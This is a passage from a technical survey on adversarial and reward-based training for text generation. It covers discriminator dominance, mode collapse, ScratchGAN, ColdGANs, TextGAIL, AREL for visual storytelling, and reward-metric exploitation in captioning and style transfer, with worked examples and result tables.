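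| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful discriminator | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Normalised reward | −1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 1.34 |
| Dominant discriminator | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 | 0.0013 |
| Normalised reward | −1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 1.34 |
| Dominant discriminator, scores changed by 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.0007 | 0.0016 | 0.0008 |
| Normalised reward | 0.87 | −1.12 | 1.12 | −0.87 |

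The tiny change reverses the sign of every reward from the dominant discriminator, but it would barely affect rewards from the useful one. If the meaningful differences have standard deviation $u$ and the random ones $n$, the meaningful share of the variance is $u^2/(u^2+n^2)$. This share is about 5% for the dominant discriminator and almost 100% for the useful one, and dividing the rewards by any number leaves it unchanged.

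Training also does little to make a dominant discriminator rank bad texts correctly. The loss on a generated text with score $D$ is $-\log(1-D)$, whose derivative with respect to the logit is $D$. The gradient at the logit is therefore 500 times smaller for a text with a score of 0.001 than for one with a score of 0.5.

### Why the generator collapses, and why it can cycle

Against a fixed discriminator, the generator maximizes its average reward, $\sum_x g(x)\,r(x)$, by writing only the text with the highest score, because the average can't exceed the largest $r(x)$. Even if the best sentence scores 0.70 and another scores 0.69, the optimal generator never writes the second. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) describes each ordinary generator update as a partial collapse toward a single output.

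Retraining the discriminator lowers the score of whatever the generator over-produces, but this doesn't necessarily make the generator spread out. Take again the language in which people write sentences A and B equally often. Let $x$ be the amount by which the generator's share of A exceeds one half, and let $y$ be A's score minus B's. In each round the generator moves toward the higher score, and the discriminator then reacts to the new $x$:

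$$x \leftarrow x + \tfrac{1}{2}y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - \tfrac{1}{2}x$$

| Round | Generator's share of A | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0 |
| 4 | 46% | −0.19 |
| 7 | 30% | +0.08 |
| 10 | 52% | +0.19 |
| 13 | 71% | −0.06 |

In round 10 the generator has almost exactly the right mixture. But A's score is still high from earlier rounds, when the generator wrote too little A, so the generator overshoots, and the cycle repeats forever. Metz and colleagues compare this cycle to rock-paper-scissors, where alternating updates with a fixed step size also fail to settle.

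If the discriminator instead catches up completely in every round, so that $y=-x$, the generator's share of A goes from 70% to 60%, then 55%, then 52.5%. A fast discriminator stops the cycling but is also more likely to dominate. *From GAN to WGAN* describes the same dilemma.

Metz and colleagues address this by making the generator's gradient account for how the discriminator will change in response over its next few updates. On images with 1,000 possible combinations of digits, and with a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, ordinary training produced 31 of the combinations on average. Looking ahead ten updates raised this to 327. The method relies on derivatives passing from the discriminator back through the generator's output, which isn't possible when that output is sampled words.

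### How ScratchGAN trains without pretraining

ScratchGAN combines several existing techniques. Its discriminator is an LSTM that scores the text after every word, and the $t$-th word receives the discounted sum

$$R_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,s-t}\,(2D_s-1)$$

where $D_s$ is the score after $s$ words. Even if every finished sentence is obviously fake, some openings are more plausible than others, so the early scores can still differ. The generator can learn to begin a sentence before it can finish one. On news sentences, the best discount $\gamma$ was 0.23, so a word gets almost no credit for anything beyond the next word or two.

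ScratchGAN uses large batches of 512 or 768 texts to reduce noise in the gradient. A batch of 512 has about 2.8 times less sampling noise than a batch of 64. The baseline is a moving average of past rewards, which helped on some datasets. The discriminator is regularised with dropout, layer normalisation and a penalty on large weights to keep it from memorising the reference texts. On the small Penn Treebank dataset, the discriminator quickly overfitted.

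The model isn't entirely from scratch, because both networks use word vectors that had already been trained on other text.

The researchers measured progress with the Fréchet embedding distance (FED), which converts sentences into vectors and compares the mean and spread of the real ones with those of the generated ones. Poor quality and missing variety both raise the distance. On news text, a SeqGAN-style model without pretraining scored 0.084 and ScratchGAN scored 0.015. The researchers added the techniques one at a time. Larger batches brought the biggest improvement and regularisation also helped a lot, though the size of each gain may depend on the order in which they were added.

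Training was stable across 50 runs that differed only in their random seed. The model never diverged or collapsed, and FED stayed at 0.018 ± 0.0008. In the best news configuration, the discriminator's learning rate was almost 100 times the generator's, which fits the idea that a fast discriminator prevents cycling. But giving the discriminator five updates for each generator update failed. Ensembles of discriminators and training against past versions did not improve results.

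### What ScratchGAN gained and lost against maximum likelihood

ScratchGAN did slightly better than maximum likelihood on FED for both news and Wikipedia sentences. It did worse on the language-model scores, which suggested that the maximum likelihood samples were more varied. On BLEU and Self-BLEU, it came closer to maximum likelihood than earlier GANs had, but still did worse. Its perplexity on unseen news was 154, against 42 for maximum likelihood and 5,725 for random guessing. This means that ScratchGAN typically gave the correct next word a probability of 0.6%, compared with 2.4% for maximum likelihood.

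Perplexity favours the maximum likelihood model, which is trained directly to minimise it. FED favours ScratchGAN, because the researchers chose ScratchGAN's final version by its FED and the maximum likelihood model's by its perplexity. BLEU is little help in comparing the two, because a simple model that counts five-word sequences wrote very poor text yet had a BLEU-5 of 20.67, almost the same as the 20.73 for real sentences.

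The researchers conclude that ScratchGAN gives up some local consistency for slightly better global consistency. The local problem is clear in the samples, one of which includes "our job quickly learn the shape and get on that way". ScratchGAN shared fewer long word sequences with the training text than the maximum likelihood model did, so it wasn't simply copying.

ScratchGAN shows that a network can learn to write rough sentences from scratch using a discriminator. It gives no practical reason to skip maximum likelihood training, which works at least as well and is much easier.

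### Adding entropy to the reward

Collapse follows from maximising the average reward, so another remedy is to maximise something else. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add the entropy of the generator's distribution:

$$J(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim g}[R(x)] + H(g)$$

For a fixed reward, the best generator is now $g(x) = e^{R(x)}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If three texts have rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, a generator that maximises the reward alone writes only the first. With the entropy term, the best probabilities are 0.49, 0.44 and 0.07.

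The reward is a sum of scores for individual words and is trained with the maximum-entropy rule from robotics. At convergence, $R(x)$ equals $\log p(x)$ plus a constant. So even when the generator is perfect, the reward is still higher for likely texts than for unlikely ones, whereas an ideal discriminator's logit would be zero everywhere. In the cycling example, the entropy term moves the generator toward an even mixture in every round, so the oscillation dies out.

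Shi and colleagues tested the method on COCO captions. Forward BLEU scores generated captions against real ones. Backward BLEU scores real captions against generated ones, so it falls if the generator leaves out common phrases. For the last column, 20 people judged each of 20 sentences per model.

| Source | Forward BLEU-4 | Backward BLEU-4 | Share judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.498 | 0.551 | 0.205 |
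| SeqGAN | 0.511 | 0.513 | 0.450 |
| LeakGAN | 0.699 | 0.549 | 0.543 |
| Shi and colleagues | 0.586 | 0.660 | 0.550 |
| Real captions | 0.598 | 0.649 | 0.725 |

LeakGAN's captions match the real ones more closely than other real captions do, but cover less of their variety. Shi and colleagues' generator is close to real text on both measures. They credit the entropy term with the extra variety, but they didn't test it separately from the per-word rewards. They still needed maximum likelihood pretraining, and the best number of epochs ranged from 10 to 50 depending on the length of the text.

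Their theoretical explanation is that $e^{R(x)}/Z$ never reaches zero, which should make the generator less likely to avoid parts of the language. This is not very convincing, because the value can still come arbitrarily close to zero. The objective is still a reverse KL divergence, so a generator with too little capacity would drop modes. On the oracle test, the method scored 6.91, slightly better than LeakGAN, but Caccia and colleagues point out that cooled maximum likelihood reached 5.50.

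### Sampling close to the mode

ColdGANs changes which texts the generator and discriminator train on. Scialom and colleagues cite an estimate that a model sampling at temperature 1 picks a very improbable word within 20 words more than 99.96% of the time. One such word can be enough for the discriminator to identify a text as generated, and its score is then a poor measure of the rest of the text.

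Sampling at a low temperature removes most of these words. Both networks need the same treatment, because discriminators turned out to be highly specialised. A discriminator trained on the most probable summaries gave ordinary samples an average 0.84 probability of being human-written. Training on a mixture of temperatures fixed this, but lowered the average score of human summaries from 0.79 to 0.69.

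The weights that correct for the cooler sampling, $g(x)/g_\alpha(x)$, can vary enormously. Suppose every word is a choice between two options with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. At a temperature of 0.2, these become about 0.88 and 0.12, so the weights per word are 0.68 and 3.4. The weight of a ten-word text then ranges from 0.02 to about 230,000. Scialom and colleagues cap the weights at 5 and add a correction term. Since texts with huge weights almost never appear in a batch, training mostly adjusts the generator's typical output.

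The best version draws most samples by nucleus sampling, which chooses each word from only the most probable words that together make up most of the probability. The reward is 1 if the discriminator classifies the text as human and 0 otherwise. The table gives results for the 60-million-parameter T5.

| Training | Questions (BLEU-4) | Summaries (BLEU-4) | Summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 19.65 | 15.94 | 40.37 |
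| GAN, temperature 1 | 18.84 | 13.23 | 36.42 |
| ColdGAN, temperature 0.2 | 20.23 | 16.04 | 40.74 |
| ColdGAN, mostly nucleus sampling | 20.55 | 16.86 | 40.61 |

This is good evidence that sampling matters, because the model and the type of reward are the same in all three GANs. On summaries, the gains over maximum likelihood are much smaller than the losses at temperature 1, while on questions the two are similar in size. Part of the gain may come from making training match the test, where the model also writes its most probable output.

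Scialom and colleagues also replaced 1% of the discriminator's negatives with texts from earlier in training, to prevent cycling. Removing these older texts made little difference. Ten runs of the best version gave very similar results.

With a larger model, BART, the discriminator seems to have improved the fluency of the generated questions but not their usefulness. Three professional English speakers rated the questions from 1 to 5. Fluency rose from 3.80 with maximum likelihood to 4.36 with ColdGAN, well above the 3.66 for human questions. Answerability fell slightly, from 4.11 to 4.01, compared with 4.22 for human questions.

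### Pretrained models, PPO and paired comparisons

Wu, Li and Yu (2020), in *TextGAIL*, suspected that earlier discriminators were too weak to give reliable rewards. They used GPT-2 as the generator and RoBERTa, a pretrained model for classifying text, as the discriminator. Using pretrained models wasn't enough by itself, since SeqGAN's method diverged even with them.

They replaced plain REINFORCE with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Let $\rho$ be a text's probability under the updated generator divided by its probability when the generator sampled it, and let $\hat R$ be its normalised reward. PPO maximises

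$$\min\big(\rho\hat R,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat R\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a good text's probability by more than 20% brings the generator no further benefit. This limits how far the generator can collapse toward a high-scoring text before the discriminator's next update.

The discriminator also compares each generated text with a human text for the same prompt. If it gives them logits $h_g$ and $h_r$, the reward is

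$$\frac{e^{h_g}}{e^{h_g}+e^{h_r}} = \sigma(h_g-h_r)$$

A prompt that lowers the logits of the human and generated texts by the same amount doesn't change the reward. But comparing the two texts can't prevent the discriminator from dominating. If the human text's logit is always 10 higher, every generated text gets a reward of about 0.00005.

Finally, 30% of the generator's training texts are human-written at first, and they receive a fixed reward. This share falls during training. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is similar to mixing in maximum likelihood training. They removed each part in turn on a task that asks for a sentence containing three given words:

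| Version | Perplexity | BLEU-2 | Distinct two-word sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TextGAIL | 14.85 | 16.23 | 9.50 |
| Discriminator without pretraining | 16.94 | 15.14 | 9.14 |
| No paired comparison | 17.26 | 13.72 | 8.40 |
| No PPO | 111.08 | Diverged | Diverged |
| No human texts in the generator's training | 132.63 | – | – |

In TextGAIL, PPO and the human texts kept training from failing, while the better discriminator mainly improved the results. Since TextGAIL needs human texts with a fixed reward, it isn't evidence that the discriminator's score is enough on its own.

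Human judges preferred TextGAIL to maximum likelihood by 59.6% to 34.6% on this task and by 60.5% to 23.4% on story endings. The two methods tied at 44.2% on news sentences generated without a prompt. Wu and colleagues suspect that the rewards were less reliable for news because the sentences were longer, averaging 27 words against 11 for captions. That would fit with small differences adding up over a text.

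TextGAIL's discriminator chose the sensible ending of a story 79.1% of the time, but only 51.2% without pretraining, which is close to chance. Most of its useful knowledge therefore seems to have come from RoBERTa. A newly trained RoBERTa classifier could still identify TextGAIL's output with 77% accuracy, compared with 94% for output from a model trained with maximum likelihood.

### What current training has kept

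ScratchGAN started from random parameters, but language-model training with a discriminator now starts from a pretrained model. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on each update and uses the mean reward of several answers to the same prompt as its baseline, where ScratchGAN used a moving average.

The entropy bonus survives inside the KL penalty. For a policy $\pi$ and a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$,

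$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)]$$

The penalty promotes variety, as Shi and colleagues' method does, but also favours text that is likely under the reference model. This keeps the entropy term from encouraging random words.

Paired comparisons are also still used. Generative adversarial distillation compares a student's answer with the teacher's, and Cai and colleagues compare a model's answer with an expert's. Cai and colleagues also use replay, although it had brought little or no benefit in ScratchGAN and ColdGANs.

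Per-word discriminators are much less common, since GRPO usually gives the whole answer a single reward. Low-temperature sampling doesn't appear to have become standard either. A large pretrained model writes far fewer broken sentences at temperature 1 than the 60-million-parameter T5 does, and GRPO needs varied answers because it learns from differences in reward within a group.

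## AREL: learned rewards for image captions and visual stories

Most of the text GANs described so far generated text without a prompt, even when they were trained on image captions. A captioning system also receives an image, and its text has to fit that image. The obvious reward is one of the metrics researchers use to rank captions. These metrics compare a caption with several that people wrote for the same image. Training on such a metric raises the score but can make the text worse, which made learned rewards attractive.

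### Training on the metric itself

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, trained caption models with REINFORCE on CIDEr, a metric that favours the short word sequences that most of the human captions share. For each image, their method samples a caption $x$ and also produces a caption $\hat x$ by always choosing the most probable word. The score of $\hat x$ serves as the baseline:

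$$\big(r(x)-r(\hat x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log g_\theta(x)$$

This baseline costs one extra caption and needs no critic. On the public test server for COCO captions, the best CIDEr rose from 104.9 to 114.7 (captioning papers often multiply it by 100). Rennie and colleagues also tried other metrics as the reward, with these results for one of their models:

| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
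|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr as reward | 106.3 | 31.9 | 54.3 | 25.5 |
| BLEU as reward | 94.4 | 33.2 | 53.9 | 24.6 |
| ROUGE-L as reward | 97.7 | 31.6 | 55.4 | 24.5 |
| METEOR as reward | 80.5 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 25.9 |

Training on CIDEr improved all four scores. Training on METEOR, which matches words between two texts and also accepts synonyms, improved only METEOR.

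Even with CIDEr, the gains at first came mostly from fragments like "with a" and "and a", although this version of the metric already had safeguards against such tricks. The researchers fixed this by counting the end-of-sentence marker as a word, which lowered the reward for unfinished sentences.

Self-critical training also made the models assign much higher probabilities to their top captions. For a photo of a bird over water, one group of models trained by maximum likelihood gave the words of its top caption a typical probability of 63%. After self-critical training, the top caption was the same, but the typical probability was 98%.

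### Metric rewards break down on stories

In visual storytelling, a system writes a story about five photos from an album, with about one sentence per photo. People can tell very different stories about the same photos. Su, Dai and colleagues (2020) note in *BERT-hLSTMs* that this makes a good reward harder to find than in captioning.

In *No Metrics Are Perfect*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a storytelling model using METEOR scores as the reward. Its average METEOR score rose from 34.8 to 40.2, but its stories contained sentences like "We had a great time to have a lot of the" and "The and it were to be the."

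| Training | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 62.3 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| METEOR as reward | 68.1 | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L as reward | 58.1 | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |

BLEU-1 probably went up because "the", "to" and "were" occur in almost any story, while BLEU-4, which depends on longer matches, fell by half. The model trained on ROUGE-L, which measures matching words in the same order but allows gaps between them, kept repeating "we the was a . and to the ."

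BLEU-3 and CIDEr have the opposite fault: they can give sensible stories very low scores. One such story, which began "I had a great time at the restaurant today", got a BLEU-3 of zero when compared with a human story about the same meal. Many of the test stories scored close to zero on both metrics, so these scores give policy gradient training little information about which stories are better.

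### Discriminators that also receive the image

A discriminator for captions has to check whether the caption fits the image as well as whether the language sounds natural. *Towards Diverse and Natural Image Descriptions via a Conditional GAN* (Dai, Fidler and colleagues, 2017) uses a discriminator that turns the image and the caption into vectors and computes a score between 0 and 1 from their dot product. It is trained to treat human captions for the image as real, and to treat both generated captions and human captions written for other images as fake. Without the mismatched human captions, the discriminator could learn to spot machine-written phrasing and ignore the image.

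The mismatched captions also change what the reward favours. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the weights on the generated and the mismatched captions, and let $p(x)$ be how often people write caption $x$ across all images. The derivation for an ordinary discriminator now gives, for an image $I$,

$$D^*(x \mid I) = \frac{p(x\mid I)}{p(x\mid I) + \alpha\, g(x\mid I) + \beta\, p(x)}$$

Suppose the generator already matches human captions perfectly, and both weights are 0.5. A generic caption with probability 0.02 for this image and 0.01 across all images scores 0.57. A specific caption with probability 0.002 for this image and almost zero for others scores 0.67. The generator therefore still gets a reward for moving toward captions that fit few other images. An ordinary discriminator would score both captions at 0.5.

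Dai and colleagues trained their generator with SeqGAN's rollouts after maximum likelihood pretraining. The results on COCO were:

| Source of caption | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Discriminator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.849 | 0.626 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.299 | 1.020 | 0.427 |
| Caption GAN | 0.207 | 0.795 | 0.602 |

Human captions score far below the maximum likelihood model's on BLEU-4 and CIDEr, so raising these scores further doesn't necessarily make captions more like human ones. In about 3,000 judgements by 30 people, the GAN's caption beat the maximum likelihood caption 61% of the time. Against a human caption, the GAN's caption won 24% of the time and the maximum likelihood caption won 9%.

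The GAN's captions were also more specific. With a generated caption as the query, the discriminator ranked the right image first among 5,000 for 14.3% of the GAN's captions and 5.1% of the maximum likelihood ones. That test favours the GAN, which was trained against this discriminator. Ranking the images by each generator's own probabilities narrowed the gap to 12.0% versus 9.9%. The discriminator also helped to choose the GAN's captions at test time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. The GAN's typical mistakes were wrong details, such as the colour of a hat or the number of people.

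Dai and colleagues also trained a discriminator whose generated negatives came only from the maximum likelihood model. On a second dataset, Flickr30k, it gave the GAN's captions an average score of 0.582, compared with 0.482 for human captions. The discriminator trained alongside the GAN gave the GAN's captions 0.456 and human captions 0.464. A frozen discriminator can thus overrate text that differs from the negatives it was trained on, as can the fixed classifiers used as rewards in style transfer.

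### Judging captions in sets

Shetty, Rohrbach and colleagues (2017), in *Speaking the Same Language*, gave their discriminator five captions of the same image at once. It measures how far each caption is from the image and how far the captions are from one another, so five near-copies are easy to recognise as generated. The generator used straight-through Gumbel-softmax. (Shetty and colleagues first tried giving the discriminator the generator's word probabilities directly, but it easily told these from real one-hot words and training failed.)

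The number of captions per set made a large difference:

| Training | METEOR | Vocabulary used |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.247 | 1,367 words |
| GAN, one caption at a time | 0.179 | 812 words |
| GAN, sets of five | 0.197 | 1,810 words |
| GAN, sets of five and feature matching | 0.207 | 2,547 words |

With single captions, the generator could collapse onto one acceptable caption per image. Feature matching adds a loss that makes the average distances in generated sets resemble those in human sets. Without it, training was unstable unless the researchers mixed in maximum likelihood updates. They also updated the discriminator five times for each generator update and trained it further whenever its accuracy fell below 75%.

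The final model used better image features. Its METEOR score was still lower than the maximum likelihood model's (0.239 against 0.272), but people found its captions about equally accurate, judging them better in 36.9% of cases and worse in 34.8%. Its vocabulary was twice as large, at 2,176 words against 1,085, though human captions used 7,253. A maximum likelihood model at a higher temperature would also use more words, and neither caption GAN paper reports a temperature sweep.

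### AREL's reward and its two objectives

Wang and colleagues developed AREL (Adversarial REward Learning) to fix the broken stories. Its policy writes the five sentences in parallel, each from the features of one photo. Those features also carry some information about the other photos. A separate reward network takes one sentence and its photo and outputs a number $R$, so a story receives five rewards.

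The rewards define a probability distribution over stories, called a Boltzmann distribution, with the same form as the best generator in Shi and colleagues' method:

$$p_\phi(x) = \frac{e^{R_\phi(x)}}{Z_\phi}$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the reward network's parameters, and $Z_\phi$ again makes the probabilities sum to 1. The reward network tries to bring this distribution closer to the human stories $p$ and further from the policy $g$, while the policy tries to approach it:

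$$\max_g \min_\phi \; \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\phi) - \mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_\phi)$$

Nobody could compute $Z_\phi$, but $\log Z_\phi$ appears in both divergences and cancels. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim g}[R_\phi(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[R_\phi(x)] + H(g) - H(p)$$

The reward network lowers this by giving human stories higher rewards than generated ones. The policy raises it by writing stories with high rewards and keeping its entropy high. Training proceeds as follows:

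1. Train the policy by maximum likelihood with scheduled sampling.
2. Sample stories from the policy. Update the reward network to widen the gap between the average reward of human stories and that of the samples.
3. Update the policy with REINFORCE, where a story's weight is $R_\phi(x) - \log g(x) - b$ and $b$ is a baseline.
4. Switch between steps 2 and 3 at fixed intervals. Wang and colleagues tried intervals of 50 and 100.

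The paper's pseudocode subtracts both gradients, but they must be added for the method to work as described. The updates are essentially those of maximum-entropy reward learning, which Shi and colleagues applied to captions without images in the same year.

### How different is this from a binary discriminator?

AREL's reward network maximises the difference between two average rewards, whereas a binary discriminator minimises a classification loss that has a best output for each text. For a fixed policy, AREL's difference has no upper limit, because doubling every reward doubles it, so the network's output needs a bound. Wang and colleagues found that unbounded functions caused severe oscillations, so they used two functions that stay between −1 and 1.

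One of these is the hyperbolic tangent. Since $\tanh(z) = 2\sigma(2z) - 1$, this version of AREL's reward has the same form, $2D-1$, that ScratchGAN used with an ordinary discriminator, and the real differences are the entropy term and the loss.

AREL's loss is slow to correct the network's worst mistakes, which are the ones a policy can exploit. Suppose the network scores a generated sentence as almost certainly real, with $D = 0.99$ and $R = 0.98$. The classification loss pushes the sentence's logit down with a gradient of 0.99. AREL's loss gives a gradient of $2D(1-D)$, about 0.02, because the hyperbolic tangent is nearly flat there. At $D=0.5$ both gradients are 0.5.

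Bounding the reward between −1 and 1 also conflicts with the Boltzmann distribution, because it makes the best sentence at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the worst. The vocabulary of 9,837 words allows about $10^{40}$ sequences of ten words, and nearly all are nonsense. Even if $10^{20}$ of them were good sentences with the highest reward, nonsense would have almost all the probability, so a policy that reached the optimum in the equations would write random words.

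AREL's policy doesn't do this, presumably because it starts from a maximum likelihood model and training stops long before any such optimum. The entropy term may also have mattered little in practice, since Wang and colleagues leave it out when they compare their objective with a GAN's.

"No Metrics Are Perfect" argues that AREL avoids the unstable and vanishing gradients that Arjovsky and Bottou found in GANs. But Arjovsky and Bottou's results don't apply directly to REINFORCE, and SeqGAN had already used a bounded score as its reward without taking a logarithm.

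### Results on VIST

VIST, the standard dataset for the task, contains 10,117 Flickr albums. Wang and colleagues used 40,098 stories for training and 5,050 for testing. For a Turing-style test, they showed crowd workers a human-written story and a generated one for the same photos and asked which was human-written. Five workers judged each of 150 sets of photos. If the generated stories were indistinguishable from human ones, workers would choose them about half the time.

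| Training | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr | Chosen as human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 13.7 | 34.8 | 8.7 | 22.4% |
| BLEU as reward | 13.9 | 34.6 | 8.9 | 23.4% |
| CIDEr as reward | 13.8 | 34.9 | 8.1 | 13.8% |
| GAN | 14.0 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 34.3% |
| AREL | 14.1 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 38.4% |

The automatic scores barely differ, but the human judgements differ a lot. CIDEr as a reward failed to raise even CIDEr, and it made the stories less convincing. (Wang and colleagues write that AREL fooled nearly half of the workers, which includes the 7.4% who were unsure.)

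The ordinary GAN accounted for most of the improvement, at 12 points above maximum likelihood. AREL added 4 more, a gap that could be chance with 750 judgements per model. Direct comparisons support AREL more clearly. Workers preferred its stories to the GAN's by 52.9% to 35.8% for relevance to the photos and by 48.5% to 32.2% for expressiveness. The margins over maximum likelihood were much wider, at 61.7% to 25.1% for relevance and 66.1% to 18.8% for expressiveness.

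Wang and colleagues also found that the models exaggerated common patterns in the data. Men appeared 2.06 times as often as women in the training stories but 3.44 times as often in the generated ones. Parties, already the most frequent event, became even more dominant. This is a mild form of the narrowing seen in other text GANs, although the paper doesn't show how much of it came from AREL rather than the other models.

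### Repeated sentences and picture captions

Modi and Parde (2019), in *The Steep Road to Happily Ever After*, retrained AREL and examined its mistakes. They compared it with two other storytelling systems, GLACNet and Contextualize, Show and Tell. The latter had won a 2018 challenge in which AREL also competed.

| System | Repeated sentences | Sentences like isolated captions |
|---|---|---|
| AREL | 19.70% | 29.01% |
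| Contextualize, Show and Tell | 15.42% | 15.79% |
| GLACNet | 2.08% | 0% |

One AREL story contains "the bride and groom were so happy to be married" twice in a row. A second kind of sentence typically begins with "this is a picture of", which suits a photo album better than a story.

Modi and Parde attribute the repetition to the design of AREL's policy, which generates its five sentences in parallel, so none depends on the words of the others. They were surprised that Contextualize, Show and Tell repeated itself nearly as often, because they describe it as generating its sentences in order. GLACNet avoided most repetition by lowering the probability of words it had already used, but its stories were monotonous in structure.

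AREL's reward probably contributed to the repetition. It scores each sentence separately, so a sentence that suits two similar photos can earn a high reward both times. Shetty and colleagues' single-caption discriminator had the same limitation. A reward for the whole story could penalise repetition, but it would give less guidance about individual sentences, and Wang and colleagues had found the separate rewards more useful. Modi and Parde didn't test the maximum likelihood version of the model, so their figures don't show whether adversarial training increased or reduced the repetition.

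### A return to hand-written criteria

*What Makes A Good Story?* (2019) went back to specifying what the reward should measure. Its method, ReCo-RL, uses REINFORCE to train on a combination of separate rewards for relevance, expressiveness and coherence. These rewards stay fixed while the generator learns, so there is no second network to keep in balance with it. The separate scores also show which criterion a low-scoring story failed. The disadvantage is that a quality like coherence has to be written as a formula, and the policy then optimises the formula rather than coherence itself.

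The ReCo-RL paper reports better results than earlier systems. But in the comparison Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) compiled in *TARN-VIST*, ReCo-RL scores below AREL on most automatic metrics, including BLEU-4 (12.4 against 14.0) and METEOR (33.9 against 35.0). The gap is weak evidence about which stories people would prefer, since these metrics hardly separated good stories from bad ones in Wang and colleagues' tests.

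*TARN-VIST* adds a reward for staying on topic. It extracts one topic from the photos and another from the human-written story, and compares both with the keywords of the generated story. It also adds a BLEU reward, which is meant to keep the language fluent. Chen and colleagues found that training on the rewards alone could raise the rewards while making the writing worse, so they gave maximum likelihood half of the weight in the total loss, following ReCo-RL.

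### Image–text similarity as the reward

CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of images and captions from the web, measures how well a text matches an image. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) uses CLIP's score as the reward, so it needs no human reference captions. The resulting captions were more distinctive, and searching with them found the right image more often than searching with the human captions.

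Grammar needed separate treatment. The formula for mismatched captions suggests why. CLIP learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, which is like setting $\alpha$ to 0 and $\beta$ to 1. The ideal logit is then

$$\log\frac{p(x\mid I)}{p(x)}$$

The logit measures how strongly a text is associated with the image, regardless of how likely people are to write it. Suppose "a dog on the grass" has probability $10^{-3}$ for this image and $10^{-5}$ overall, while the list "dog frisbee grass" has probabilities of $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-13}$. The sentence gets a logit of 4.6 and the list gets 9.2, although people are a million times more likely to write the sentence for this image.

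The paper's remedy was to fine-tune CLIP's text encoder with artificial negative captions, so that the reward also covers grammar. These negatives add a term to the formula's denominator that grows when text is badly formed. Dai and colleagues used generated captions for the same purpose in their discriminator, but those captions changed as the generator did. The artificial negatives are fixed, so they cover only the kinds of bad grammar that someone thought to include.

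*Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) applies GRPO to captioning as an alternative to self-critical training. According to the paper, self-critical training optimises the metric directly but is limited. The two methods compare sampled captions with different baselines. Suppose four sampled captions score 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and the caption made from the most probable words scores 1.5. Self-critical training uses 1.5 as the baseline, so it makes all four less likely. GRPO uses the mean of the four, 1.1, so it makes the caption that scored 1.4 more likely. Changing the baseline doesn't change what the metric rewards, so a model trained with GRPO on CIDEr could still learn to end its captions with "and a" if the end-of-sentence marker were left out of the scoring.

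## Text style transfer: exploiting an attribute classifier

Text style transfer means rewriting a sentence to change one attribute, such as its sentiment or formality, while keeping the rest of its content. For example, changing the sentiment of "The food is delicious" should give "The food is awful". Few datasets contain the same sentence in two styles, so maximum likelihood training usually has no target sentences, whereas AREL could learn from human stories about the same photos. Sentences labelled by attribute are much easier to find. Yelp restaurant reviews, for instance, come with star ratings, and researchers treat reviews above three stars as positive and those below three as negative. A classifier trained on such labels can score any rewrite, and many systems have used this score as a reward.

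### What an attribute classifier measures

Let $p_+$ be the distribution of positive reviews and $p_-$ that of negative ones. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of both, its ideal logit is

$$\log\frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)}$$

Like CLIP's score, the classifier's score ignores how likely people are to write the text at all. "Great great great" can therefore score higher than "the soup was great". Hardly any positive reviews contain it, but it can still score high if even fewer negative reviews do.

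A fixed classifier keeps rewarding "great great great" however often the generator writes it. Updating the classifier against the generator means training it to label generated texts as not positive. If all its negatives are generated texts, the ideal logit becomes $\log(p_+/g)$, as for an ordinary discriminator. If the repetition has probability $p_+ = 10^{-12}$ in positive reviews, its ideal logit drops to about −23 once it makes up 1% of the generator's output ($g = 10^{-2}$).

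### Softened sentences and language-model scores

*Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) used a classifier to train a generator that produces text from two codes, one for the attribute and one for everything else. The classifier's input is a softened sentence made of blended word vectors, as with Gumbel-softmax, but the blends are weighted by the generator's probabilities, with no random noise added.

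Their classifier also learns from generated sentences, but it cooperates with the generator instead of opposing it. Each generated sentence is labelled with the attribute the generator was supposed to produce. This helps when labels are scarce. With 250 labelled sentences, 70.7% of the generated sentences had the right sentiment according to a separate classifier, against 67.9% for a similar model without a discriminator. But if the generator produces an odd sentence when it is supposed to produce a positive one, the update trains the classifier to label the odd sentence as positive.

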